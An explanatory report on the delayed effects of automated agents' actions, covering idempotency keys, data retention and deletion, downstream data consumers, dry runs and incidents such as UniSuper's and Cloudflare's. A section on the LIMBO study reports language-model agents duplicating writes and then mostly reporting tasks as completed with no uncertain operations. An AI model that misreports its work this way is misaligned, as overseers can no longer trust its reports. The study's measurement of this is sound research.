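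Services eventually delete idempotency keys and then treat a retry as a new request. Stripe may remove a key once it is 24 hours old. The billing company Chargebee keeps keys for only 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*). The payment company Adyen keeps them for at least 7 days, but doesn't check whether a request sent to one region repeats a request sent to another. FIFO queues in SQS detect repeated messages for 5 minutes (AWS, *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*). An agent that retries yesterday's failed charge with the same key may therefore charge the customer twice.

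### How often language-model agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher at Microsoft, measures what language-model agents do when they can't tell whether a write succeeded. Li built LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for social media, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. A typical task is to announce a release on two platforms, open a ticket and email a summary. In each task, the agent is asked to perform every action exactly once.

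During the task, LIMBO causes a fault in one of the writes. It has twelve fault modes:

- **Four timeouts:** the request never takes effect, takes effect but the reply is lost, takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or takes effect between 40 seconds and 2 hours after.
- **Two general server errors (HTTP 500):** the write has taken effect in one and not in the other.
- **An interrupted batch:** half the rows are saved before a timeout.
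- **A double delivery:** the agent sees an ordinary success, but the request has taken effect twice.
- **Four plain failures:** a temporary outage, a lasting outage, a limit on the number of requests, and a renamed field.

The agent can check the services, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator for help. It finishes by reporting the task's status and any operations it is unsure about. LIMBO then grades the attempt, called an episode, against a ledger of every effect that occurred. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

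Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. The table shows how often the models duplicated a write when each fault occurred. It omits GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the write took effect | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the write took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout with the request still in flight | 56% | 70–71% |
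| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well on lost replies because they usually checked whether the write had taken effect before trying again. This failed when the request was still on its way, because the check found nothing, the agent sent the request again, and then the original arrived. Duplicates occurred in 69% of the 297 episodes in which an agent resent such a request within a minute, compared with about 1% of the 84 in which the agent never resent it.

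Models differed in how often they duplicated requests in flight. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and xAI's Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. On double deliveries, all eight models had almost the same duplication rate because no error prompted them to act. Only an idempotency key on the first request could have prevented the duplicate, and only two of LIMBO's eleven non-idempotent writes accepted one.

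The agents rarely reported the problem, so a manager reading their reports would usually have had no reason to look for a second charge. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

When Li removed the instruction to perform each action exactly once, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could reveal, and from 58% to 71% on requests still in flight. Real instructions often omit this requirement, so the main results may understate how often duplicates occur.

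LIMBO causes faults deliberately, so the study doesn't measure how often real requests arrive late. Its services are simulated, and its tasks come from only twelve templates, which leaves wide margins of error. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's 25% runs from 13% to 42%. No other group appears to have repeated the study. But the gap between 0.5% and 56% is too large to be due to chance, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it.

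### Why checking cannot always prevent a duplicate

Li proves that an agent cannot avoid duplicates by checking alone unless it knows how late a request can arrive. Suppose a write without a key times out. In world A, the request is lost and will never take effect. In world B, it takes effect δ minutes after the timeout. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent receives the same timeout in both worlds.
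2. Until the late request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both worlds. If the checks lag behind by λ minutes, the effect stays hidden for another λ minutes.
3. In world A, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again. Suppose it always does this within T minutes.
4. In world B, if δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has seen exactly the same things by that time. It therefore sends the request again here too.
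5. The original request then takes effect, and the action has happened twice.

If an agent always finishes within 10 minutes and its checks lag by 2 minutes, a request that takes effect after 13 minutes will cause a duplicate. An agent that waits longer can tolerate a longer delay, but a long enough delay will always cause a duplicate. The agent can avoid this by leaving some tasks unfinished or by asking someone who can see the request in flight. If the service publishes a maximum delay, the agent can also wait that long, plus the lag, before checking.

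A second proof shows that keys are enough to make an action happen exactly once. The agent sends the request with a key and repeats it with the same key until the service acknowledges it, so the action happens at least once. The service acts on only one request with that key, whether it is the original, a retry or a copy made by the network, so the action happens at most once. For a batch, the service must also be able to resume from where it was interrupted.

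The second proof assumes that the service stores the key for as long as any copy may still arrive. If the service keeps keys for only 30 minutes, a retry could succeed after one minute and the original could arrive after 40, when the service can no longer recognise it as a duplicate.

### When a check misleads the agent

A check that lags can be worse than no check. Suppose an agent sends an email at 12:00:00 and gets a timeout 30 seconds later. The email goes out at 12:01:30, but the Sent folder runs two minutes behind, so the email won't appear there until 12:03:30. The agent knows about the lag and waits two minutes after the error. At 12:02:30 the folder is still empty, so it sends a second email. It should have counted the two minutes from when the first email went out, but it had no way of knowing that time.

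In Li's tests, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a request still in flight caused a duplicate, and 99% of them relied on lagging checks. Across all faults in which the write took effect, frontier models duplicated 31% of non-idempotent writes with a lagging check, 28% with an up-to-date check, and 13% with no check. The rates for lagging and up-to-date checks are so close because even an up-to-date check can't show a request in flight. When only the reply was lost, agents that checked before resending caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases with a lagging check and 0.8% with an up-to-date one.

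Agents did better on writes they had no way to check because they asked for help. Frontier models referred the problem to the operator in 87% of these cases. When a check was available, they usually relied on it and took an empty result as proof that nothing had happened. The 13% figure may make asking the operator look more effective than it is, because the simulated operator always gave a correct answer within 15 minutes and only one of the simulated platforms had no check.

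Li also tested a guard, a program between the model and its tools that attaches keys where possible and checks before allowing a retry. The guard helped the weakest of the four models tested but made OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol less cautious. It notified Sol that it would check before any retry. On requests in flight, Sol then asked for help in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard could not detect requests in flight any better than Sol could.

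### Waiting compared with using keys

Waiting works well when the longest delay is short and known. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds (plus any lag) before checking completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate, compared with 43% when it waited 60 seconds.

Real delays may have a long tail, with most short and a few very long. Li modelled this with delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours. Success in the table means completing the task with no duplicates, and the times are simulated.

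| Method | Success | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's usual behaviour | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every write accepts a key; the model attaches it | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Every write accepts a key; the guard attaches it | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Even an hour was long enough for only 82% of the delays. A program given the exact arrival time of each late request reached 99%, but took 19.5 minutes on average, far longer than using keys did.

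Keys were less than 100% effective because agents did not always use them correctly. When agents reused the original key on a late request, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The failures came from 56 retries whose first attempt had no key and two in which the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The figures may still be too favourable for services that keep keys only briefly. Chargebee keeps them for 30 minutes, and about a quarter of the delays in Li's model would be longer than that.

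When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

### What an agent can read before sending

An agent with access to a queue can read most of what it needs before acting. In SQS, the `GetQueueAttributes` request returns approximate message counts, according to AWS's *Resources required to process Amazon SQS messages*. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, also reports the age of the oldest message. This is often more useful than the count, because a million messages could take ten minutes or a day to process, while a three-hour-old message shows that the consumer is well behind. AWS's *Available CloudWatch metrics for Amazon SQS* states that this age excludes messages that consumers repeatedly receive and fail to delete, so a message that has been failing for days may not show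 up.

| What to find out | Where to look | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Queue depth | Counts of waiting, delayed and in-flight messages | Whether old messages will meet the change |
| Delay | Age of the oldest message | How far behind the consumer is |
| Retry policy | Visibility timeout, delivery limit and retention period | When a failed message will return, move or disappear |
| Key support | The service's documentation or the tool's list of inputs | Whether a repeat is safe, and for how long |

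Reading the messages themselves is riskier. Each view on the AWS website counts as a delivery, and too many views can send a message to the dead-letter queue, according to AWS's *Why are my Amazon SQS messages unexpectedly sent to a DLQ?*. An agent checking whether any waiting messages use the old format should look for a log or a stored copy instead.

The agent should also check whether its own software retries failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, when automatic retries were hidden from the model, the share of faulted episodes without a duplicate or other failure fell from 72% to 50%. If the write doesn't accept a key, turning these retries off lets the agent decide what to do after a timeout.

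The backlog and retry policy of a queue the agent can access are *readable now*. A request waiting inside another company's service is *held by others*. Whether the next reply will be lost is *not determinable in advance*, so the agent has to attach an idempotency key to the first attempt.

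## When does stored data expire or get deleted?

Services delete files, tables, logs, backups, idempotency keys and queued messages once they reach an age set by a retention rule. An agent that changes such a rule, or stores data where one already applies, may see no effect until the next sweep, a scheduled job that removes data past its limit. Many systems keep the deleted data recoverable for a while, so the loss becomes final only when that period ends.

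### From marking to destruction

Most deletions have three stages. The system marks the data as deleted, keeps it recoverable for a grace period, and then destroys it.

BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data, works this way. It can divide a table into partitions, such as one for each day, and delete each partition at a set age. If the limit is 30 days, the partition for 1 June expires as 2 July begins, because BigQuery counts from the end of the day in UTC. According to Google Cloud's *Manage partitioned tables*, BigQuery then marks the partition for deletion, and a background process may take several days to delete it. If the process finishes on 4 July, users can normally restore the data until 11 July with a feature called time travel. For seven days after that, only Google's support staff can recover it, according to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel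 and fail-safe*.

Some deletions have no grace period. In an Amazon S3 bucket without versioning, an expiry rule permanently removes files. If versioning is on, S3 instead hides the file with a delete marker and keeps the old version, according to AWS's *Expiring objects*. A separate rule can later delete old versions permanently.

The periods below come from documentation by AWS, Google Cloud, Snowflake and Microsoft, and from Conduktor's *retention.ms* for Kafka, a message log that many programs can read.

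| Stored item | When deletion starts | How long recovery is possible |
|---|---|---|
| File in Amazon S3 | The first midnight UTC after the file reaches the rule's age | Not at all without versioning |
| BigQuery partition | At its expiry date, if it has one | 2 to 7 days (default 7), then 7 more through Google |
| Snowflake warehouse table | When someone drops it | 1 day as standard, up to 90 on the Enterprise edition, then possibly 7 more through Snowflake |
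| Old versions of data in a Microsoft Fabric warehouse | After 30 days by default (1 to 120) | Until that deletion |
| Kafka message | After 7 days by default | Not at all |
| Log in Amazon CloudWatch | Never by default; otherwise after 1 to 3,653 days | Not at all |
| AWS encryption key | 7 to 30 days after someone schedules it (default 30) | Until the wait ends |
| File in Google Cloud Storage | When a person or rule deletes it | 7 days by default; 7 to 90, or none |

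Kafka's retention limit applies whether or not anyone has read the messages. If a consumer stops for nine days under the default seven-day limit, it may miss about two days of messages.

Soft delete, in the last row, keeps deleted files restorable for a set time, but it does not help if someone deletes the whole project that contains them. Google recommends backing up important data in a different project.

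### Data that remains, and data about to go

Data can easily appear to be gone when a copy remains. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase a passport scan, and an agent deletes the file from Google Cloud Storage, lists the folder and finds it empty. Ordinary listings leave out soft-deleted files, which Cloud Storage keeps for seven days by default. During that time, anyone with the right permission can still restore the scan.

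Lengthening a retention period can also preserve data that was already due for deletion. According to AWS's *PutRetentionPolicy*, CloudWatch typically takes up to 72 hours to delete logs that have passed their retention limit. If an engineer raises the limit from 30 days to 365 during that time, logs awaiting deletion may remain stored for another 11 months.

The opposite mistake is to treat data as safe when it already has a deletion date. An S3 bucket's expiry rules delete files even if its access policy denies every action to every user, so an agent that sees the policy forbids deletion might wrongly conclude that the files will stay.

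Extending a grace period after a deletion may not help either. If a BigQuery table had a two-day time travel window when someone deleted it, raising the window to seven days afterwards doesn't extend the deadline for recovering that table. Someone still has to restore it or save a snapshot of it within the original two days.

### Shortening a retention period

Shortening a retention period often affects data that is already stored, whereas lengthening a grace period usually protects only data deleted after the change. Suppose a company keeps 90 days of sales records in daily BigQuery partitions, and an engineer cuts the retention period to 30 days. The 60 oldest partitions expire immediately instead of one a day over the next two months. If nobody needs them until a quarterly report five weeks later, both recovery periods will probably have ended.

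An engineer who notices the deletion in time can lose the data again while restoring it. If the table is partitioned by a date column, BigQuery immediately expires any partition copied into it that is older than the table's expiration limit. The engineer therefore has to lengthen the limit first or restore the records to another table.

S3 and CloudWatch also apply new rules to existing data. In an example from AWS's *Managing the lifecycle of objects*, a 30-day rule added today queues every file already over 30 days old for removal. According to the University of Waterloo's *POSTPONED*, a planned one-year limit on staff chat messages would likewise have deleted all messages from before 8 June 2020 when it took effect on 8 June 2021.

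Some settings affect only new data. For example, changing a BigQuery dataset's default table lifetime does not affect existing tables, according to Google Cloud.

This kind of loss is *readable now*, because before changing the limit, the engineer could have queried `INFORMATION_SCHEMA.PARTITIONS` to list the table's partitions and counted those more than 30 days old. If an S3 rule selects files by tag, an agent may be able to stop a deletion by removing the tag, even after the rule takes effect, because S3 checks tags again just before deleting. Changes to the rule itself can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

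### KPMG's lost chats

In August 2020, the accounting firm KPMG lost the personal chats of 145,000 Microsoft Teams users because of a misapplied retention policy. According to MSPoweruser, an IT executive tried to remove one user's account from the policy on 15 August and instead applied it to the whole company.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (2020) explains how such a change spreads, though it was written without direct knowledge of the incident. Teams stores compliance records of personal chats in users' mailboxes. A background program applies the policy to these records and deletes the old ones. The mail system then passes the deletions to Teams, which removes the messages from its database and then from users' devices. Files shared in chats survived because they were in a separate storage service, and channel conversations because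 they had their own retention settings.

Microsoft told KPMG that it could not recover the chats. A backup of the mailboxes could have restored the compliance records for legal searches, but Microsoft provided no way to turn those records back into chats.

The number of people covered by the edited policy would probably have revealed the mistake. That number should have fallen by one, and a second person could have checked this before the administrator saved the change.

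### How deleted rows come back

In a distributed database, a deletion can reverse itself if one machine misses it. Cassandra records each deletion with a marker called a tombstone. By default, it keeps the tombstone for at least ten days, so that a machine that was offline can learn of the deletion when it returns. According to Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones*, the deleted data can reappear if the machine stays away for longer, as in this example:

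1. On 1 June, machines A, B and C all have a copy of a customer's record. C loses its network connection.
2. On 2 June, an agent deletes the record. A and B store a tombstone, but C doesn't receive it.
3. On 12 June, the ten days end. During routine maintenance, A and B discard the record and its tombstone.
4. On 14 June, C reconnects. Nothing on A or B now shows that anyone deleted the record, so a repair copies it from C back to both of them.

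If C had returned on 8 June, a repair would have copied the tombstone to C instead.

On 2 June, the agent could have read the table's grace period and seen that C was offline, but it could not have known how long C would stay offline. The record's return was therefore *not determinable in advance*. On 14 June, it was *readable now* for the engineer about to reconnect C, who could have erased C's data first and replaced it with a fresh copy from the other machines.

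Kafka has a similar problem with a shorter limit. Red Hat's *Topic configuration properties* says Kafka keeps deletion markers for one day by default, so a program that copies data from Kafka and falls more than a day behind may keep records that others have deleted.

### Certificates, credentials, leases and keys

Some things expire unless someone renews them, including websites' security certificates, many login credentials, and leases like those that lapsed during the AWS outage of October 2025.

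An agent can cause this kind of expiry without changing the thing that expires. Suppose a certificate lasts 90 days, and a program renews it when 30 days remain. The day after a renewal, an engineer blocks a network port that the program needs. The website works for another 89 days, although renewals start to fail after 59. Anyone can read the end date from the certificate, but to foresee the outage, the engineer also needs to know that renewal depends on the port.

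Losing an encryption key can make data permanently unreadable even if nobody deletes the data. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, but the key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, according to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*. Programs that need the key therefore fail during the waiting period, while the customer can still cancel the deletion.

This warning can come too late. AWS services often encrypt data with a second key, called a data key, and use the main key only to unlock it, so a server that has already unlocked its data key can keep working without the main key. Suppose an agent schedules a main key for deletion after seven days, and the server that depends on it next restarts on day 12. The server runs normally throughout the waiting period but can't read its data after the restart, and by then AWS can't restore the key.

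Before scheduling a deletion, an agent can check on AWS's website when each key was last used. But AWS doesn't record how much data a key protects, and a key for a yearly archive may look abandoned. Disabling a key is safer than deleting it, because the customer can enable it again at any time.

### UniSuper's unknown expiry date

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost one of its main computing systems in May 2024 because of an expiry date it didn't know about. The system was a private cloud, a group of machines that Google ran for UniSuper alone. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google's staff had set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one input blank. This caused the tool to apply a default one-year term, which the staff didn't know about. When the term ended, Google's system deleted the private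 cloud.

Google notifies customers before it carries out a deletion they requested. UniSuper hadn't requested the deletion of its Google cloud, so it received no notice. Its online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

The deletion covered both of the private cloud's zones (separate groups of data centres), so the second zone couldn't protect it as it might have if only one had failed. UniSuper's other private clouds survived because the one-year term didn't apply to them. Its backups in the same region survived because they were in Google Cloud Storage, a separate service. Engineers used these backups and another company's backup software to restore the data.

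For UniSuper, the expiry date was *held by others*. Google's staff could probably have found it, since they searched the system's database and reviewed every other private cloud for the same risk after the incident. They had little reason to look earlier. Google had replaced the internal tool with an automated process in late 2023, but this did not remove the term the tool had set.

A blank value also caused Cloudflare's outage in February 2026. Engineers could connect that outage to the release because it followed within minutes, whereas the gap at UniSuper was a year.

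### Where to find an expiry date

Some expiry dates can be looked up on the object itself. For a file in S3, the `head-object` command returns the expiry date and the name of the rule that set it, according to AWS's *Why isn't the lifecycle rule on my Amazon S3 bucket working*. The command returns this only for the current version of a file, so an agent has to read the bucket's rules to find out when old versions will be deleted. For an AWS key awaiting deletion, `DescribeKey` gives the exact deletion time, which may be up to 24 hours after the scheduled waiting period ends.

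Other expiry dates depend on a policy set at a higher level. In Kafka, if a topic (a named stream of messages) has no retention period of its own, the server's default applies, according to Apache Kafka's *Topic Configs*. An agent that lists the topic's overrides, sees no retention period, and assumes messages are kept forever could lose them after a week.

The type of account can also limit how long data is kept. In BigQuery's free sandbox, tables expire after 60 days. Openbridge, a company that loads customers' data into BigQuery, warns that a billing problem can move a paying account into the sandbox, where the same limit applies.

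An expiry date set by an undocumented default is the hardest to find. After creating a resource, an agent can read back all its settings, including those it left blank, and look for an end date. This works only if the service shows the setting to whoever is checking, and in the UniSuper case only a Google employee could have seen it.

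## Who else uses the data being changed?

Programs often copy data or calculate new results from it, so a change to one table can later alter reports, search results and predictions elsewhere. These programs read the data on their own schedules, and the agent making the change may not know they exist.

### How a change reaches derived data

Derived data is data that a program has copied or calculated from other data. An export is a table copied to a file, usually for another program or organisation. A materialised view is the stored result of a database query, kept so that the query doesn't have to run again for each reader. A search index lists the records that contain each word, and a dashboard displays charts and totals. Machine-learning models use features, which are input values such as the number of orders a customer placed last month.

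Derived data stays the same until something refreshes it. In PostgreSQL, a person or a scheduled job must run a command to refresh a materialised view. According to PostgreSQL's *REFRESH MATERIALIZED VIEW*, the command replaces the view's entire contents and discards the old ones, so nobody can compare old and new afterwards unless they saved a copy. BigQuery can refresh materialised views automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to materialized views*.

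The longest delay is the consumer's refresh interval plus the time the refresh takes. Suppose a shop moves its kettles from the "kitchen" category to "appliances" at 10:05 on a Monday.

| Consumer | Refresh | When the change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Website search | Every 15 minutes | Monday, 10:15 |
| Sales dashboard | Every hour | Monday, 11:00 |
| Export to the accountants | Every night at 2:00 | Tuesday, 2:00 |
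| Model that forecasts demand | Retrained every Sunday | Sunday |
| Report to the board | Every quarter | Up to three months later |

On Monday afternoon, the dashboard's figures for kitchen goods differ from the accountants', although both systems are working properly. As with caches, delays can add up when one consumer reads from another. A dashboard that refreshes every hour from a table rebuilt every night can be 25 hours out of date.

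*Zero-Scan Data Quality* (Verma, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors more than 200,000 tables at LinkedIn. New data arrives at widely varying times, even in tables that should update daily, so a consumer can't easily tell a late update from a failed one.

### Changes that break loudly and changes that pass silently

Some changes stop a program that uses the data from working, as when the payroll program could not find the dropped column of bank codes. The error may appear weeks after the change, but its message usually includes the name of the missing column.

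Other changes leave the data in a form that the consumer accepts, so it produces wrong results without an error:

- A column of weights changes from kilograms to pounds. The values are still numbers, and a delivery program charges customers for more than twice the weight.
- Null, the database's marker for a missing value, gets a new meaning. Suppose 80 of 100 customers gave a product an average of 4 stars and the other 20 gave no rating. If an engineer replaces the nulls with zeros, the average falls to 3.2.
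- An import runs twice and duplicates every order. Total sales double, but the average order stays the same, so a dashboard that shows only the average looks normal.
- A table with one row per order changes to one row per item, with the order's total repeated on each row. A program that adds up the totals now counts a three-item order three times.

*Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) concerns errors that accidentally change the data's level of detail. These errors typically surface only after consumers have used the data. The paper argues that engineers should design pipelines (chains of data-processing steps) so that these errors can't be written, because the checks that would catch them seldom run on the data that triggers them.

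### A silent error in a weekly average

Suppose a shop receives the same number of orders each day, worth £60 on average including 20% sales tax. On Friday, an engineer changes the order table to store prices without tax, so the average becomes £50. The sales manager's dashboard shows the average over the last seven days, and an alert fires if that average falls more than 10%, to below £54.

| Day | Average for the day | Average over seven days |
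|---|---|---|
| Thursday | £60 | £60.00 |
| Friday | £50 | £58.57 |
| Saturday | £50 | £57.14 |
| Sunday | £50 | £55.71 |
| Monday | £50 | £54.29 |
| Tuesday | £50 | £52.86 |

After d days of wrong prices, the seven-day average is 60 − 10d/7. The alert fires on Tuesday, the fifth day. Until then, the fall could be mistaken for a slow week. A check that prices lie between £1 and £500 would never fire.

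The average also recovers slowly. If the engineer corrects new orders from Wednesday onwards but not the ones already stored, the average doesn't return to £60 until the following Tuesday, when the last wrong day drops out of the calculation.

An alert on the daily average would have fired on Friday, but it would also produce more false alarms because daily figures vary more. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports complaints about false alarms from focus groups with 37 people who run machine-learning systems. One team therefore investigated a shift only if several measures moved together.

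### Why silent errors are found late

A silent error doesn't stop any program, so someone has to notice that a result looks wrong. One participant in a study by Leest and colleagues said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Problems with data were the most common kind of failure in the study, reported in six of its seven sessions. Another participant's team noticed only after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data.

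According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), the symptom of a fault usually appears several steps downstream. Different teams often own those steps, so the person who sees the wrong figure may not know who changed the data.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives rough figures for silent failures in one system that runs a language-model agent. People reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures, and detecting failures took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing them. One system can't establish a general rate, and the study left out errors that tests had caught early.

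At LinkedIn, an old data-processing job began marking every record in an important table as inactive and dropped about 3% of the rows. The error affected 17 downstream applications and reports to customers. In another incident, the share of missing values in a model's features rose sharply, and staff found the problem manually three days later.

LinkedIn's monitoring now uses statistics, such as row and null counts, that the storage system records whenever a program writes data. It usually warns within 5 minutes, whereas scheduled scans of the data take 2 to 24 hours. Verma and colleagues believe that it would have caught the missing values on the first day, which is plausible because it counts nulls directly. They also believe that monitoring data arrival times would have revealed the inactive records within minutes. This is less certain, because a job can write wrong values on time.

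### Consumers that nobody declared

An undeclared consumer is a program that uses data without its owner's knowledge. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how these consumers accumulate at a company like theirs. A team writes its model's predictions to a file or log that others can read. Engineers elsewhere, often working to a deadline, use the most convenient data available. If access is open, they don't need to ask, and the owner has no reason to find out.

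Correcting an error in data can cause harm if a program that uses the data already compensates for the error. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and the program that controls the heating subtracts two from each reading. If someone repairs the thermometer, the program calculates 18 degrees in a room that is at 20, and turns the heating up. Sculley and colleagues warn that models trained on a badly calibrated input adjust to it in the same way.

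In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI for uses such as health care and conservation. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes growing harm downstream. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The slowest came from changes in the physical world, such as a camera that had moved, so these delays may not be typical of deliberate changes to a table.

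### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network failed around the world after engineers changed the permissions on a database. One of the database's consumers was a query that read the names of a table's columns. It supplied Bot Management, a service that uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a program instead of a person. According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure developed as follows:

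1. Every five minutes, the query listed the columns of one table, and software used the list to build a file of the model's features. The file went quickly to every server.
2. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that let database users see details of underlying tables that they could already read.
3. The query specified the table's name but not which database it was in. It therefore began to return duplicate rows from a second database.
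4. The model normally used about 60 features, and the traffic software had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit.
5. The newer version of the traffic software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors.

The same file therefore caused an obvious failure in one version of the software and a silent one in the other. According to the report, the file doubled in size, but the list must have more than tripled to grow from about 60 features to more than 200.

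At first, the failures came and went because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. The query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part of the cluster. Each new file replaced the previous one everywhere, so the whole network could fail and then recover five minutes later. Once every part had the change, every file was bad and the failures became continuous.

This pattern led engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped new files at 14:24 and had restored an old one by 14:30. All services were working normally by 17:06.

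As in Google Cloud's outage of June 2025, a gradual release gave little protection because the data it affected spread everywhere quickly. Before the change, an engineer could have run the query from a test account with the new permissions and counted the rows. The engineer would have needed to know about the query, but it ran every five minutes, so it would probably have appeared in even a short log.

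### Unity's loss from bad training data

Unity, which makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside games, had a slower and more expensive problem in 2022. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to help advertisers find suitable players. Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) attributed a fall in advertising growth to two issues. A fault in the platform had made Pinpointer less accurate, and some of Unity's training data had lost its value, partly because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer.

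Growth slowed in February and March, but this wasn't obvious from Unity's total revenue, which rose 36% for the quarter because sales of its tools for creators rose 65%, according to its press release *Company delivered record quarter with $320 million in revenue* (2022).

Unity estimated that the problems would cost it about $110 million in 2022, with roughly 60% of this in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. These shares add up to 100%, so the estimate apparently excludes revenue already lost in February and March. It covers both problems and the delay to new products while Unity fixed them. Unity did not give a separate figure for the bad data.

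Recovery took months because Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain and improve the model, and then wait for advertisers to spend more, whereas Cloudflare could restore an old file. Unity (2022) reported that second-quarter revenue had grown by only 9%, and its chief executive described the advertising business as still returning to "stable footing". Growth was 13% in the third quarter, according to Unity (2022), compared with an original plan of up to 36% for the year. By then, the weaker economy may also have slowed growth.

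Unity didn't explain what was wrong with the customer's data, when the data arrived or how staff found the problem. The customer might have been able to check its data before sending it but could not have seen how Unity's model would use the data, so for the customer, the effect on Unity's revenue was *held by others*.

### What an agent can find out about consumers

An agent with enough access can look for consumers in several records before it changes a table.

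| Record | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Query log | Which accounts read the table, and how often | Readers who last used it before the log begins; people who share an account |
| Access grants | Who is able to read the table | Whether they ever do |
| Subscriptions | Who receives updates or scheduled reports | Anyone who fetches the data without subscribing |
| Data contract | What the owner has promised consumers | Undeclared consumers, and assumptions that nobody wrote down |

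A query log can miss infrequent readers if it covers too short a period. If a report runs once every 90 days and the log covers the last 30, the agent has only a one in three chance of seeing it. The agent can also compare the log with the table's access grants. An account that has permission to read the table but doesn't appear in the log could belong to an occasional reader, and the agent can ask the account's owner.

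Once the agent has found a consumer of the data, it needs to know when that consumer refreshes. For a materialised view in BigQuery, Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot materialized views* gives read-only queries that return the refresh interval, the permitted staleness and the time of the last refresh. With these, the agent can work out when the effect will appear before it changes the data.

A data contract is an agreed description of features of a dataset, such as its columns, their types and which values may be missing. Software can enforce parts of it. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) recommends checkable agreements between processing steps, partly because untrusted AI agents may now change production data. Without such agreements, useful information is easily lost. In an example from *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026), one step removes all the nulls from a column, but there is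 no way to record this for later steps.

Verma and colleagues propose storing rules with each table and rejecting any write that breaks them before consumers can read it. For example, a rule could require that fewer than 5% of user identifiers are missing. But a rule requiring only that the price be a positive number would have allowed the change from £60 to £50. It would also have needed to specify whether the price included tax.

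An agent that can read the checks consumers run on the data can also learn what they expect, including things the data's owner never promised. LinkedIn's downstream teams run about 22,000 such rules a day on data they receive, and about half of these concern row counts, missing values or ranges.

If the agent can't identify every consumer, it can leave the old column unchanged and put the new values in a second column. Existing programs then continue to read the old values. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed version of the data for a similar reason, but warn that old versions become outdated and take effort to maintain.

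System records don't show what happens to a copy after it leaves the system. A log may show that an accountant downloaded the order table on 3 March, but not that they pasted it into a spreadsheet and sent it to a bank. Later corrections to the table won't appear in the spreadsheet, and any effects of its use are *held by others*, such as the bank.

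## What do dry runs and plan diffs show, and what do they miss?

Dry runs and plan diffs preview a change without making it. Many commands have a dry run mode, which shows what that command would do. Tools that manage whole systems can produce a plan diff, a list of differences between the system's recorded state and the requested state. These previews catch many immediate mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. They show much less about delayed effects, because they cover the first change to the system but not what other programs do afterwards.

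### Four kinds of preview

Options with the name "dry run" can compute very different things, so an agent needs to know which kind it is using.

| What the preview computes | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the caller has permission | Amazon EC2's `DryRun` | What the operation would do |
| Which objects the command would touch | `rsync --dry-run`, `git clean -n` | What uses those objects |
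| Whether the server would accept the request, and what it would store | Kubernetes' server-side dry run | What happens after storage |
| Differences between recorded and requested state | Terraform plans, CloudFormation change sets, Azure what-if | Anything the tool doesn't manage |

The EC2 dry run shows the least. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, it checks authorisation without carrying out the operation. An agent that tries it before shutting down a rented server learns whether it has permission, but not what the server is running. EC2 returns either result as an error, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. An agent that treats every error as a failure could wrongly conclude that it lacks permission.

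The same option does more in some other AWS services. According to AWS, its encryption key service also checks the details of the request. Kinesis Data Streams, which carries continuous streams of records, gained a dry run on 1 September 2026. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) describes it as checking, without reading or writing any data, whether a request would succeed.

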